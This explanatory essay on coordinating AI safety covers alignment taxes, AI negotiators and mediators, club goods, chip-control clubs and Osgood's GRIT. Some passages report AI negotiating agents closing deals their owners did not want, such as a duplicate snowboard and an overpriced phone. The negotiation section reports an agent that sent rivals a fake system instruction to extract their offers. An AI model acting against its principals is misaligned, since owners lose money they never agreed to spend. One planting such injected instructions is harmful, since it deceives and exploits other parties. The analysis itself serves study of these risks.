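Take again five developers with independent risks of 2% a year, or 9.6% together, and suppose a new method would reduce a developer's risk to 0.2%. The combined risk falls to 1.0% if all five use the method and to 2.8% if only four do, so most of the reduction is possible without the fifth. But if the developer that refuses is by far the most reckless, most of the danger remains, as in the earlier example of one reckless actor among five.

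A developer will weigh the method's drawbacks against the share of the benefit it expects to receive. The method may need more computing power, delay a release or make the model less useful, and researchers call these drawbacks an "alignment tax". A method with few drawbacks can therefore protect the world better than a stronger one that few developers would choose. Suppose five developers each pose a 2% risk. If only two developers use a method that removes 90% of each user's risk, the combined risk is 6.3%. If all five use a method that has no drawbacks but removes only half of each user's risk, the combined risk is 4.9%.

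Developers adopt a method most readily when it improves their product. Alignment researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The method became a standard part of building chatbots without the need for a treaty, because it made models more useful to customers. It also helped make AI more profitable, and the most popular safety methods could keep having this side effect.

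### Safety work that also advances capabilities

Some safety measures need advanced AI to work, and some safety research makes AI more capable, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". For example, better ways to see how a model reaches its answers could help people supervise it, but could also help them build more powerful and riskier systems. A government may therefore keep a safety advance secret to avoid strengthening a rival. Companies can also exploit the overlap by presenting ordinary capability improvements as safety work, which is called "safety-washing".

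Whether publishing such a method is worthwhile depends on how much it speeds up others. Suppose the method halves each developer's annual risk from 2% to 1%, but also helps new developers build equally dangerous systems. If the number of developers rises from five to seven, the combined annual risk falls from 9.6% to 6.8%. If it rises to fifteen, the combined risk increases to 14%. In this example, publication lowers the combined risk as long as the number of dangerous developers does not double.

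The paradox does not affect all safety work. Blomquist and colleagues list several kinds that developers can separate from capabilities:

- tools that detect harmful output
- tests of safety properties
- procedures for responding to incidents
- tools for auditing a model's behaviour
- shutdown mechanisms and access controls

Blomquist and colleagues' list of work that remains closely tied to capabilities includes technical alignment research, reliability improvements, evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning, and methods for supervising AI systems at scale. The border between the two lists is uncertain. Evaluations appear on both, and the same researchers suggest elsewhere that some interpretability tools could be separable, although interpretability is also their example of the paradox. Researchers therefore need to judge each tool individually rather than by its field.

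Separable research is a good starting point for a single funder, because publishing it gives rivals little help in a race. But most of it is meant to detect or contain a model's dangerous behaviour, and only the entangled research is meant to give the model better goals. If people can't reliably contain very capable systems, they will need both kinds.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive results through trusted intermediaries or disclosing them only in part, to spread the main safety ideas while protecting technical details. This could persuade a government to share results it would otherwise keep secret. But a developer that does not receive the details may be unable to use the method, and an accident in its laboratory could still harm everyone else.

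## Negotiation gains that add up deal by deal

A benefit is additive if it grows with each deal or participant and does not vanish when one party stays out. For example, a developer that refuses to publish a safety method may still sell it to one partner, and that deal does not depend on what anyone else does. AI could produce many additive benefits by making it easier for people, companies and governments to find deals that both sides prefer to no deal.

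### What one deal is worth

Suppose the owner of a bicycle would sell it for $30 or more, and a buyer would pay up to $80. These limits are their reservation values, the worst price each would accept. Negotiators call the range between them the zone of possible agreement. The joint surplus, the two sides' total gain, is 80 − 30 = $50 at every price in that range, and the price only divides it. At $38 the seller gains $8 and the buyer $42, while at $65 the seller gains $35 and the buyer $15. If they haggle so hard that one of them walks away, they lose the whole $50.

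A better negotiator can therefore help its owner by closing deals that would otherwise have failed, which adds to the joint surplus, or by getting a better price, which takes money from the other side.

### Fifteen possible deals

A group of n parties contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has a chance q of making a deal with a joint surplus of s, the expected total is

E = n(n − 1)/2 × q × s

Six parties form 15 pairs. If each pair has a 60% chance of a deal worth 10, the expected total is 15 × 0.6 × 10 = 90. If one party refuses every deal, the other five still form 10 pairs, and the expected total is 60. If the benefit instead required all six parties to agree, the same refusal would reduce it to zero.

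Nobody in this group is a required party, because each party's absence reduces the total by only a third. With n similar parties the share lost is 2/n, or a tenth in a group of twenty. Holdout power also shrinks, since a party can demand better terms only in its own deals. The result changes if one party matters much more than the rest. If deals with one of the six were worth 50 each and all other deals 10 each, the expected total would be 210 with that party and 60 without it.

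The formula also assumes that each deal has value by itself, which is not true for a land developer who needs every plot or for armed groups that must all disarm together.

### How AI could find more deals

Many deals never happen because nobody looks for them. Forethought imagines AI systems that learn what their owners want from documents and short interviews, search in the background for suitable partners, and ask questions only when they are unsure about something important.

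AI could also search for better terms when a deal covers several issues. Suppose a landlord and a tenant must settle how long a lease lasts and when it starts. Getting their way on the length is worth 8 points to the landlord and 2 to the tenant, and these values are reversed for the start date. Meeting halfway on both issues gives each of them 5 points, but letting the landlord choose the length and the tenant choose the date gives each of them 8. Negotiators call this exchange of concessions logrolling. It gets harder to do by hand as contracts grow, because ten clauses with four options each allow more than a million versions.

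The two sides need to know each other's priorities to find the better lease. But a tenant who admits to caring a lot about the date gives the landlord a reason to charge for it. The kind of neutral mediator Forethought proposes could reduce this risk by keeping each side's answers private.

### What no mediator can do

People may still lie when their answers are confidential. Suppose a mediator asks the bicycle's seller and buyer for their reservation values and sets the price halfway between them. If both tell the truth, the price is $55. If the seller claims to need $60 instead of $30, the price rises to $70. If the buyer also lies and claims he would pay at most $50, the mediator finds no possible deal, and the $50 surplus is lost.

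The mediator could remove the reason to lie by charging the buyer whatever value the seller reports and paying the seller whatever value the buyer reports. Neither side's report would then affect its own price. But the buyer would pay $30 and the seller would receive $80, so someone else would have to supply the $50 difference.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this difficulty is general. If a buyer and a seller each know only their own reservation value, and neither can be certain in advance that a mutually beneficial price exists, then no procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone takes part at an expected loss. The theorem covers long rounds of haggling as well as sealed reports, because for any procedure in which people gain by lying, there is another that produces the same results and gives them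 no reason to lie. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for procedures in which people have no reason to lie.

The loss can be moderate. If both reservation values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, half of all pairs could gain by trading. Under the best procedure without a subsidy, a pair trades only if its joint surplus is at least 25, which is true of 28% of all pairs. The missing trades are the least valuable ones, so the traders still get 84% of the possible gains.

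A more intelligent mediator cannot overcome this limit, because it comes from each party's freedom to lie and walk away. But the theorem does not apply if everyone already knows that some price would suit both sides, or if the mediator can check what the parties report, as a confidential AI auditor might. Parties who are more honest than the theory assumes can also do better.

### AI agents bargaining with each other

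*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. These agents bargained with one another over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job offer in a total of 180,098 negotiations. The researchers used another model to rate each agent's instructions for warmth and dominance.

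Warm agents earned more on average because they reached deals more often, and warmth was associated with a larger joint surplus. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones. Dominant agents claimed the most in these deals, but dominance was also associated with a greater risk of getting nothing. The participants chose their own instructions, however, so warm agents may have differed from cold ones in other ways. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent that was told only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, and it struggled to gain much even for itself.

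A party can walk away from a deal only if it has an alternative. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautioned that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

One of the agents that claimed the most value did so by sending its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers, from opening to final, and promising that it would not see the answers. A neutral mediator that held both sides' secrets would be an attractive target for the same trick.

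Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested bargaining with private information more directly. In their game, a buyer who knows how well a product will sell negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who does not. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played it 9,840 times. They made a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible joint surplus, before subtracting losses from delay. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory, and this delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible surplus.

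Stronger models created more surplus and made fewer serious mistakes. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. How the two sides divided the surplus depended more on which company made the model than on how strong the model was. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's.

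The level of patience specified in each agent's instructions affected the division even more. A company can therefore increase its share by choosing this setting well, without making the deal better for the two sides combined.

### AI agents bargaining for people

In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), each employee had $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

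Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, everyone had Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. The extra $27 came from the buyer, so it did not increase the joint surplus.

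Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Some of these extra deals may have created new value, but others may have been deals that a Haiku user would otherwise have made. The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06.

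Two agents can also agree on a deal that one owner would not have wanted. One of Anthropic's agents bought a snowboard identical to the one its owner already had. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone although the buyer had hoped to spend $500. If the phone was worth $500 to the buyer, the deal left the buyer $400 worse off.

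*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI can increase the joint surplus. In the study, 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. An AI adviser suggested offers in one game, an AI coach commented on players' draft offers in another, and players could let an AI delegate bargain for them in the third. Only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. With the adviser and the coach, people often changed or ignored proposals that would have created more surplus. Yet 44% of the players liked the adviser best, and only 19% preferred the delegate.

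The delegates also helped the other players. Those who bargained for themselves gained 21.6% more when others used a delegate, because they received better offers. Human players missed many good trades in this game, so a better negotiator could add a lot. Where people already find most of the worthwhile deals, a better negotiator may mainly change the price.

A small advantage in price adds up over many deals. In the example with 15 pairs, each party expects 15 if all deals split the surplus evenly. If one party has a better agent and takes 8 of the 10 units in each of its deals, it expects 24 and the other five expect 13.2 each, while the total stays at 90. The other five still gain from trading, but they fall behind the sixth, which matters if they are also competing with it to build more powerful AI.

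### Mediating political disagreements

AI can also mediate between people who disagree about a policy. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces a mediator called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings in a simulated election to select the leading statements. The members then vote on those statements and criticize the winner, and the system writes revised versions.

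The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and had one member of each group write a statement for the others. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for success, so this result is weak evidence about how AI would perform against professional diplomats. In other groups, members' views moved closer together after AI mediation, but not after they simply exchanged opinions.

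Later work has raised further doubts. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the system gave minority views more than their proportional weight after processing the criticisms. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's objection that deliberation should not aim at consensus. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it. Participants' time is another limit, because they still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them.

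Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments didn't have to give anything up. A group could endorse a statement in favour of higher taxes without any member paying more, so members had little to gain by misleading the mediator. Rival companies dividing a market or governments settling a border would have much stronger reasons to lie.

### Deals that harm outsiders

The total of 90 counts only what the two sides of each deal gain. If every deal also left outsiders 12 worse off, the nine expected deals would produce a net loss of 18.

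Price-fixing is the standard example. Suppose two rival car parks serve the drivers from the earlier example with green and red permits (120 cars if parking is free, and ten fewer for each extra dollar). Each car admitted costs the owners $2. Competition pushes the price down to about $2, and 100 cars park. If an AI mediator helps the owners agree on a joint price, they will charge $7, admit 50 cars and share a profit of $250, while the drivers lose $375. A joint price for the two permits would have helped drivers because they needed both, but the car parks are substitutes, so a joint price removes the competition that protected drivers.

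Forethought warns about price-fixing and also about AI companies colluding against the rest of society. Privacy makes this hard to prevent. A matching service that keeps everything secret can help criminals find accomplices, while one that exposes what its users want can help governments and companies surveil them. Forethought still expects some versions of these tools to do more good than harm, partly because they would also help the rest of society organize against abuse, but it has no experiments to support this. Competition authorities could require a mediator to keep records of deals between rivals, though the rivals would then have to trust the authorities with their secrets.

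Trade in AI can harm outsiders too. When a company rents computing power to a reckless developer, the deal may benefit both of them and increase everyone else's risk of a catastrophe.

### From small deals to a larger agreement

Five careful developers can gain 60 by trading among themselves while a sixth builds a dangerous system. Even if the five also exchange safety methods, most of the danger remains when the sixth is far more reckless, as in the earlier example with one reckless actor. To reduce the danger much further, someone has to reach a deal with the sixth developer or otherwise restrain it.

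Small deals might make that larger one easier to reach by building trust. In the minimum-effort experiments, fixed pairs learned to rely on each other by playing repeatedly. There is little comparable evidence for AI negotiators. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-off negotiations, and in Project Deal, a single company's agents represented all the traders, who already worked together.

Even a long record of honest dealing protects only against cheating that would gain a party less than it would lose. Suppose one of the six parties expects to earn 15 a year from its deals, and the others would stop trading with it for ten years if it broke a promise. It would then lose 150 by cheating, which is enough to deter it from cheating for a gain of 100, but not from secretly continuing an AI project it expects to be worth 1,000.

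Small deals may be more useful for testing the negotiators. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even superintelligent negotiators could fail to agree if different developers built them independently. One might refuse an offer that the other considered generous because their standards of fairness differed, or mistake a real threat for a bluff. Human standards of fairness also vary. In experiments where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, average offers from Western students were usually 42% to 48% of the sum, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

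Liang and Xu's results are partly reassuring because models from different companies almost always reached a deal, though they divided the surplus differently. However, the researchers' instructions gave both sides the same starting probabilities, which removed one cause of failure that worries the Center on Long-Term Risk. Rival governments would not share beliefs so completely. The center suggests that developers could agree on compatible training methods early, while none of them knows whose interests a given fairness standard would favour. Frequent low-stakes negotiations between different companies' models could help developers find incompatibilities while a breakdown still means only a lost sale.

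## Benefits reserved for members

A company that buys computing power gets something its rivals do not, so it has a reason to make the deal. Governments could use the same incentive to spread AI safety rules by reserving benefits for countries that accept the rules. These benefits would be club goods, which members share and outsiders cannot have.

### How exclusion changes the decision to join

James Buchanan published the theory of clubs in 1965 to close what he called the "awesome Samuelson gap" between purely private and purely public goods. A purely private good is best used by one person or family, a purely public good can be shared by everyone, and a swimming pool lies in between. As Essential Scholars (2023) explains, extra members reduce each person's share of the pool's cost, and Buchanan worked out the best pool size and number of members together.

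Suppose a club's swimming pool costs $9,000 a year, and crowding costs each member $10 for every other member. The total cost per person is $990 with ten members, $590 with thirty and $740 with sixty, so the club should stop growing at thirty. A club for AI safety has more reason to keep growing, because each new member's restraint protects the others. But some of its benefits would also suffer from crowding. Two members cannot both have the same chip, and sixty governments will find it harder to keep a secret than ten would.

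Suppose AI safety rules cost each of five countries 5, and each country's compliance is worth 2 to each of the other four. If all five comply, each gains 8 − 5 = 3. But a country that refuses while the others comply gains 8, so nobody complies. If countries that comply also receive a members-only benefit of 6, each does 6 − 5 = 1 better by complying than by refusing, whatever the others do, so all five comply.

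A penalty of 6 on outsiders would create the same incentive as the reward. Once all five actors have joined, the penalty applies to no one, but someone must still supply the reward to every member.

Some benefits grow as more members join. Suppose members exchange reports of AI accidents, and each receives reports worth 2 from every other member. If joining still costs 5, each member of a club of three would receive 4 and lose 1 overall, while each member of a club of four would receive 6 and gain 1. The club therefore needs four founders, and after that every newcomer gains by joining. A minimum participation clause can protect the founders by keeping the rules from taking effect until four have signed. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) finds that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the agreement also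 includes such a clause.

### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) explains that climate agreements without a members-only benefit tend to stay small or require little of their members. In a simple version of the problem, each unit of emissions cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting x units costs the country that makes the cut x²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, while each country in a group of m cuts m units if it counts the benefits to all members.

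With two members, each nets 2 and would net only 1.5 by leaving. With three, each nets 4.5 whether it stays or leaves. With four, each nets 8 but could net 9.5 by leaving, because the other three would still cut three units each. Nordhaus likewise finds that stable groups of identical countries have only two or three members, however many countries there are.

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members all put a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, for example $25 a ton. They would also charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. A tariff based only on the carbon emitted in making the imports would miss most emissions, because most come from producing things that aren't exported. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of its electricity.

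The table gives Nordhaus's estimates for the United States when all other high-income countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | Join, no tariff | Stay out, no tariff | Join, 4% tariff | Stay out, 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
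| Effect of tariffs on trade | 0 | 0 | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | −1.2 | 7.0 | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion better off staying out, but with the tariff it is $44.1 billion better off joining. Much of that gain comes from the tariffs it would charge the remaining outsiders, but even without this income it would be $7.4 billion better off joining.

Nordhaus then modelled the choices of 15 regions covering the whole world. None joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, all or nearly all of them joined if the tariff was 2% or more. At a price of $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. But at $100, not every region joined even with a 10% tariff.

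The higher price fails because cutting emissions gets much more expensive while the tariff penalty stays the same. An AI club would have a similar limit. A government might agree to require safety tests in exchange for access to chips, but it probably would not give up frontier development for decades, as it would have to under MIRI's treaty. The chips would also be worth less to a country that could not use them to train frontier models.

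Nordhaus assumes that countries would change trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and warns that the scheme could endanger open trade. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, find that an embargo stabilizes a global agreement in some cases but is unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive in others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, show that when countries decide separately whether to link trade to a public good, the link is at best a coordination game with an unreliable outcome.

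### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It bans members from trading these chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-members. The threat of this ban was enough to make countries join, so members never had to impose it.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the threat was credible because members would benefit from carrying it out. If only some countries had stopped making CFCs, production could have moved to the others, a shift economists call leakage. Banning trade with outsiders would reduce leakage. The treaty also limits each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, which makes it less profitable to stay outside and export to members.

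Under a 1990 amendment, rich countries also pay the extra costs that poor countries incur by complying, and they had contributed over $2.5 billion by 2009. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), Barrett explains that the payments kept poor countries from losing by joining, and the trade threat meant they would be worse off if they refused. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* also credits the treaty's technical help. Every country had joined by 2009.

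CFCs were an unusually easy problem, though, because fairly cheap substitutes existed and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell those substitutes. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a dangerous frontier system unless they can make an equally capable system that is safe.

### What an AI club could reserve

Advanced chips are the most promising benefit because few companies can supply them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain. Withholding chips also slows non-members' work on dangerous systems.

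A club could also reserve access to frontier models, since a developer can refuse to serve customers in a particular country. But outsiders can download open-weight models that are only months behind. Early access is still valuable to people who protect critical software, as the defenders selected for Project Glasswing found.

Keeping safety information from outsiders could hurt members too. If members discover that a training method makes models deceive their users and tell only one another, an outside developer may use the method and cause an accident that harms everyone. Members have a better case for briefly withholding details of an unfixed software flaw, because sharing them more widely makes a leak to attackers more likely.

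Market access is valuable to almost every country but harder to control. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from places that do not meet international standards. The Montreal negotiators planned a similar ban on products made using the restricted chemicals but abandoned it because experts judged it unworkable.

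Members could ban the sale of unapproved AI models and services, much as the Montreal Protocol bans trade in refrigerators that contain CFCs. Banning goods designed with unapproved models would be harder, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used one to design a car part.

### Certification, chips and shared benefits

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country's regulator would supervise its developers, and the organization would check whether the regulator met common standards. This would reduce the risk of inspectors taking a company's secrets abroad. The proposal borrows from existing bodies for civil aviation, shipping and combating money laundering. It covers only civilian AI, so a certified country's military could still build a dangerous system.

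GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that a few major countries could start the scheme and require each new member to restrict trade with uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues point out that this requirement reverses the usual enforcement problem, in which each country prefers to let others bear the cost of punishing an offender. Under the scheme, a country that refuses to enforce the rules can lose its own certification, so members would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

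Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Officials would begin by giving each chip a unique identity and recording it in a registry. Later they would track who owns the chips, conduct random audits and possibly use security features built into the chips. Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep needing vast numbers of chips, and acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the plan.

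*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adds an explicit promise to share AI's benefits. The United States and its allies would lead a group committed to regulating frontier AI, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and keeping non-members from undermining the arrangement. Members in poorer regions could choose among subsidized access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for their own experts, and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to take the lead in deciding which benefits would make membership worthwhile.

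Sharing benefits can also make it easier for a country to leave. O'Keefe warns that a member might break the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. Suppose a member gives up 5 a year and receives benefits worth 6. After five years, it is 5 ahead. If it received all five years' benefits at the start, as chips worth 30, it could leave after one year and be 25 ahead. Sharing access to a model on the developer's servers is safer because the developer can cut off that access.

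Members may also fight over how to divide the benefits. Nordhaus describes three regions that can share 300 if any two agree on the division. Two of them can replace an equal split of 100 each with 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third. The region with 80 can then offer one of the others a better deal, so no division is stable. Paying for agreed costs, as the Montreal Protocol does, leaves less to bargain over than an open-ended promise to share AI's wealth.

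### Existing AI clubs and chip controls

Governments have so far restricted AI technology mainly according to their alliances. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses the term "strategy of control" for policies that would keep cutting-edge AI within a small club of American allies. Such a club can slow outsiders down, but it gives them no reason to adopt safety rules if they still couldn't join.

The Biden administration's final chip export rule divided the world into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, while countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy the chips. Most other countries fell in between. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying.

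Countries still value access to American AI. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. This is evidence that AI partnerships can attract countries that have poor relations with one another, but not that members will accept limits on dangerous development.

The Biden rule grouped China with other countries under arms embargoes, regardless of the safeguards its developers used. To make chip controls an incentive for safety, the United States would have to tell Chinese companies which safeguards would win them access, and the companies would have to believe that promise.

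### Rival suppliers

Exclusion gives outsiders a reason to make the restricted goods themselves. In the example where a country gives up 5 to join and gets 6 in return, it no longer gains by joining if it can replace more than a sixth of that benefit at home. China is far from replacing foreign chips, since Huawei produces about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. But each restriction makes investment in Chinese chips more attractive. O'Keefe accepts that an independent Chinese chip supply would seriously weaken the club unless China were a member.

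Restrictions can also damage the diplomacy that a wider agreement needs. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American effort to slow Chinese developers has impeded an international framework for AI safety. Supporters of the controls can reply that China would have less reason to bargain if it already had all the chips it wanted. That reply works only if the United States is willing to trade chip access for restraint and makes the offer while China still depends on foreign chips.

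### Members that break the rules

A government may join for the benefits and then ignore the rules. A punishment that requires the offender's cooperation can be weak, as it was under the Kyoto Protocol. A country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tons was supposed to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But Barrett points out that, before agreeing to take part in that period, the country could demand a new limit generous enough to cancel the penalty.

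The other punishment was to bar the country from trading emission permits. Barring a large seller would raise the price of permits, so buyers had a reason to oppose it. An AI club could face the same difficulty when expelling a member that buys billions of dollars' worth of chips. Writing automatic suspension into each country's law would make the threat more credible, though governments can change their laws.

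The United States would be especially hard to punish because it supplies many of the benefits. The club could not credibly threaten to cut it off from Nvidia's chip designs or American models. The Netherlands and Taiwan could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and finished chips, but both depend on American security guarantees. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to check the most powerful members, but these would help only if the United States accepted decisions it disliked.

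### Danger from outside the club

Nordhaus's club can succeed without everyone because each country's emissions add to the total. With a carbon price of $50 and a tariff of 6%, two of the 15 regions stay out, yet the club still gets over 90% of the possible gains. An AI club could fail to prevent a catastrophe if just one developer stayed out.

In the earlier example, five developers with a 2% risk each had a combined annual risk of 9.6%. If four join a club and each reduces its own risk to 0.5%, the combined risk falls to 3.9%, about half of which comes from the outsider. If a shortage of chips also halves the outsider's risk, the total falls to 3.0%. If exclusion instead makes the outsider rush and doubles its risk to 4%, the total is 5.9%, still below the original 9.6%.

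The club does better to withhold chips than safety information. A developer with fewer chips may take longer to build a dangerous system, while one without a safety method may build the same system with fewer safeguards. Members could publish their safety methods and accident reports but supply chips only to countries that let others check how they use them.

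## Unilateral steps that invite a response

A club needs several founders who have already agreed on its rules. When two rivals trust each other too little for that, one of them can still take a small step alone. The psychologist Charles Osgood developed a method for this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, and called it GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). One side announces and makes a small unilateral concession to invite a matching one, then takes larger steps if the rival matches it.

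### The rules of GRIT

Osgood believed that each superpower armed largely out of fear, and that each took the other's weapons as proof that its fear was justified. Talks rarely broke this circle, because both sides suspected each other's offers too. A concession that has already happened is harder to dismiss as a trick. Osgood's advice on how to make one comes down to five rules:

1. Announce the step in advance and explain that it belongs to a plan for reducing tension. A rival that notices an unexplained cut in weapons may put it down to weakness or a shortage of money.
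2. Carry out the step on schedule, in a way the rival can check, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
3. Invite a response, but do not demand one or dictate its form. A government that would never give in to an ultimatum can then choose a concession of its own.
4. Keep the ability to retaliate. Osgood wanted the United States to keep enough nuclear weapons to strike back after an attack, and to resist any attempt to exploit a concession without going further than that.
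5. Enlarge the steps if the rival matches them. If it does not, continue with small ones for a while, since a suspicious rival may ignore the first.

GRIT differs from tit for tat, the strategy of copying the rival's last move. Two hostile players who both use tit for tat will stay hostile, and GRIT gives one of them a way to end the hostility. GRIT also differs from a conditional promise, which is safer to make, but the rival learns less from it because the side making it gives up nothing until both sides are bound.

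### What ten small steps risk

Suppose a company would lose 10 by making a concession that gives its rival 15, and the rival could do the same in return. If both concede, each gains 5. If the company concedes everything at once and the rival does nothing, the company loses 10. It should take that risk only if the chance that the rival will reciprocate is more than two thirds.

Now suppose the company divides the concession into ten steps that cost 1 each, and stops as soon as the rival fails to match one. If the rival ignores the first step, the company loses 1. If the rival will match either every step or none, the company should start if the chance of a response is above one sixth. Even if it took three unmatched steps before giving up, it would lose only 3.

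Larger steps later need not add much risk. The company could concede 1, then 2, 3 and 4, which reaches the same total in four rounds. An unmatched fourth step would cost it 4, but by then it would have gained 3 from the first three rounds. It could never end up more than 1.5 behind.

This approach can fail if both sides know which step is last. A purely selfish rival has no reason to respond to the company's last concession. A company that foresees this will not make that concession, so the rival has no reason to respond to the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Both sides do better if neither knows when the exchange will end. In this example, a rival that expects at least three more rounds gains more by matching a step than by taking the benefit without responding.

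### Lindskold's experiments

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested GRIT in the 1970s and 1980s with students who played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a scripted opponent. In the GRIT version, the opponent declared that it wanted to cooperate, announced its moves in advance, and then made them. Lindskold and Collins reported in 1978 that this script drew more cooperation than tit for tat from both individuals and groups. In later experiments, it also worked on people who had started out as competitors.

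These results support Osgood's claim that announcements matter, because tit for tat involves just as much willingness to cooperate but no explanation of its moves. They are weaker evidence on whether anyone would start such a sequence, since the experimenters scripted the first mover's moves. The students also faced a single opponent who always told the truth, and they lost very little if a concession was wasted.

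### Kennedy, Gorbachev and Bush

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni read the following months as a real-world trial of ideas like Osgood's. Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country would stop making strategic bombers. The Soviets dropped their objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the Americans dropped their objection to full status for Hungary's UN delegation. By August the two governments had agreed on a hotline and signed the treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests.

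Etzioni noted that many of these concessions required little sacrifice. The United States had little need for more atmospheric tests at the time, and the Soviets were probably phasing out the bombers anyway. This fits a theory that gestures work by reducing fear, but it also suggests that neither side gave up anything it wanted to keep. Kennedy's speech cannot explain all of the Soviet response, because in it Kennedy announced that Khrushchev had already agreed to test-ban talks in Moscow. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with the West.

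A similar step failed two decades later. In August 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans carried on because they wanted to test new weapons. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times and ended it in February 1987.

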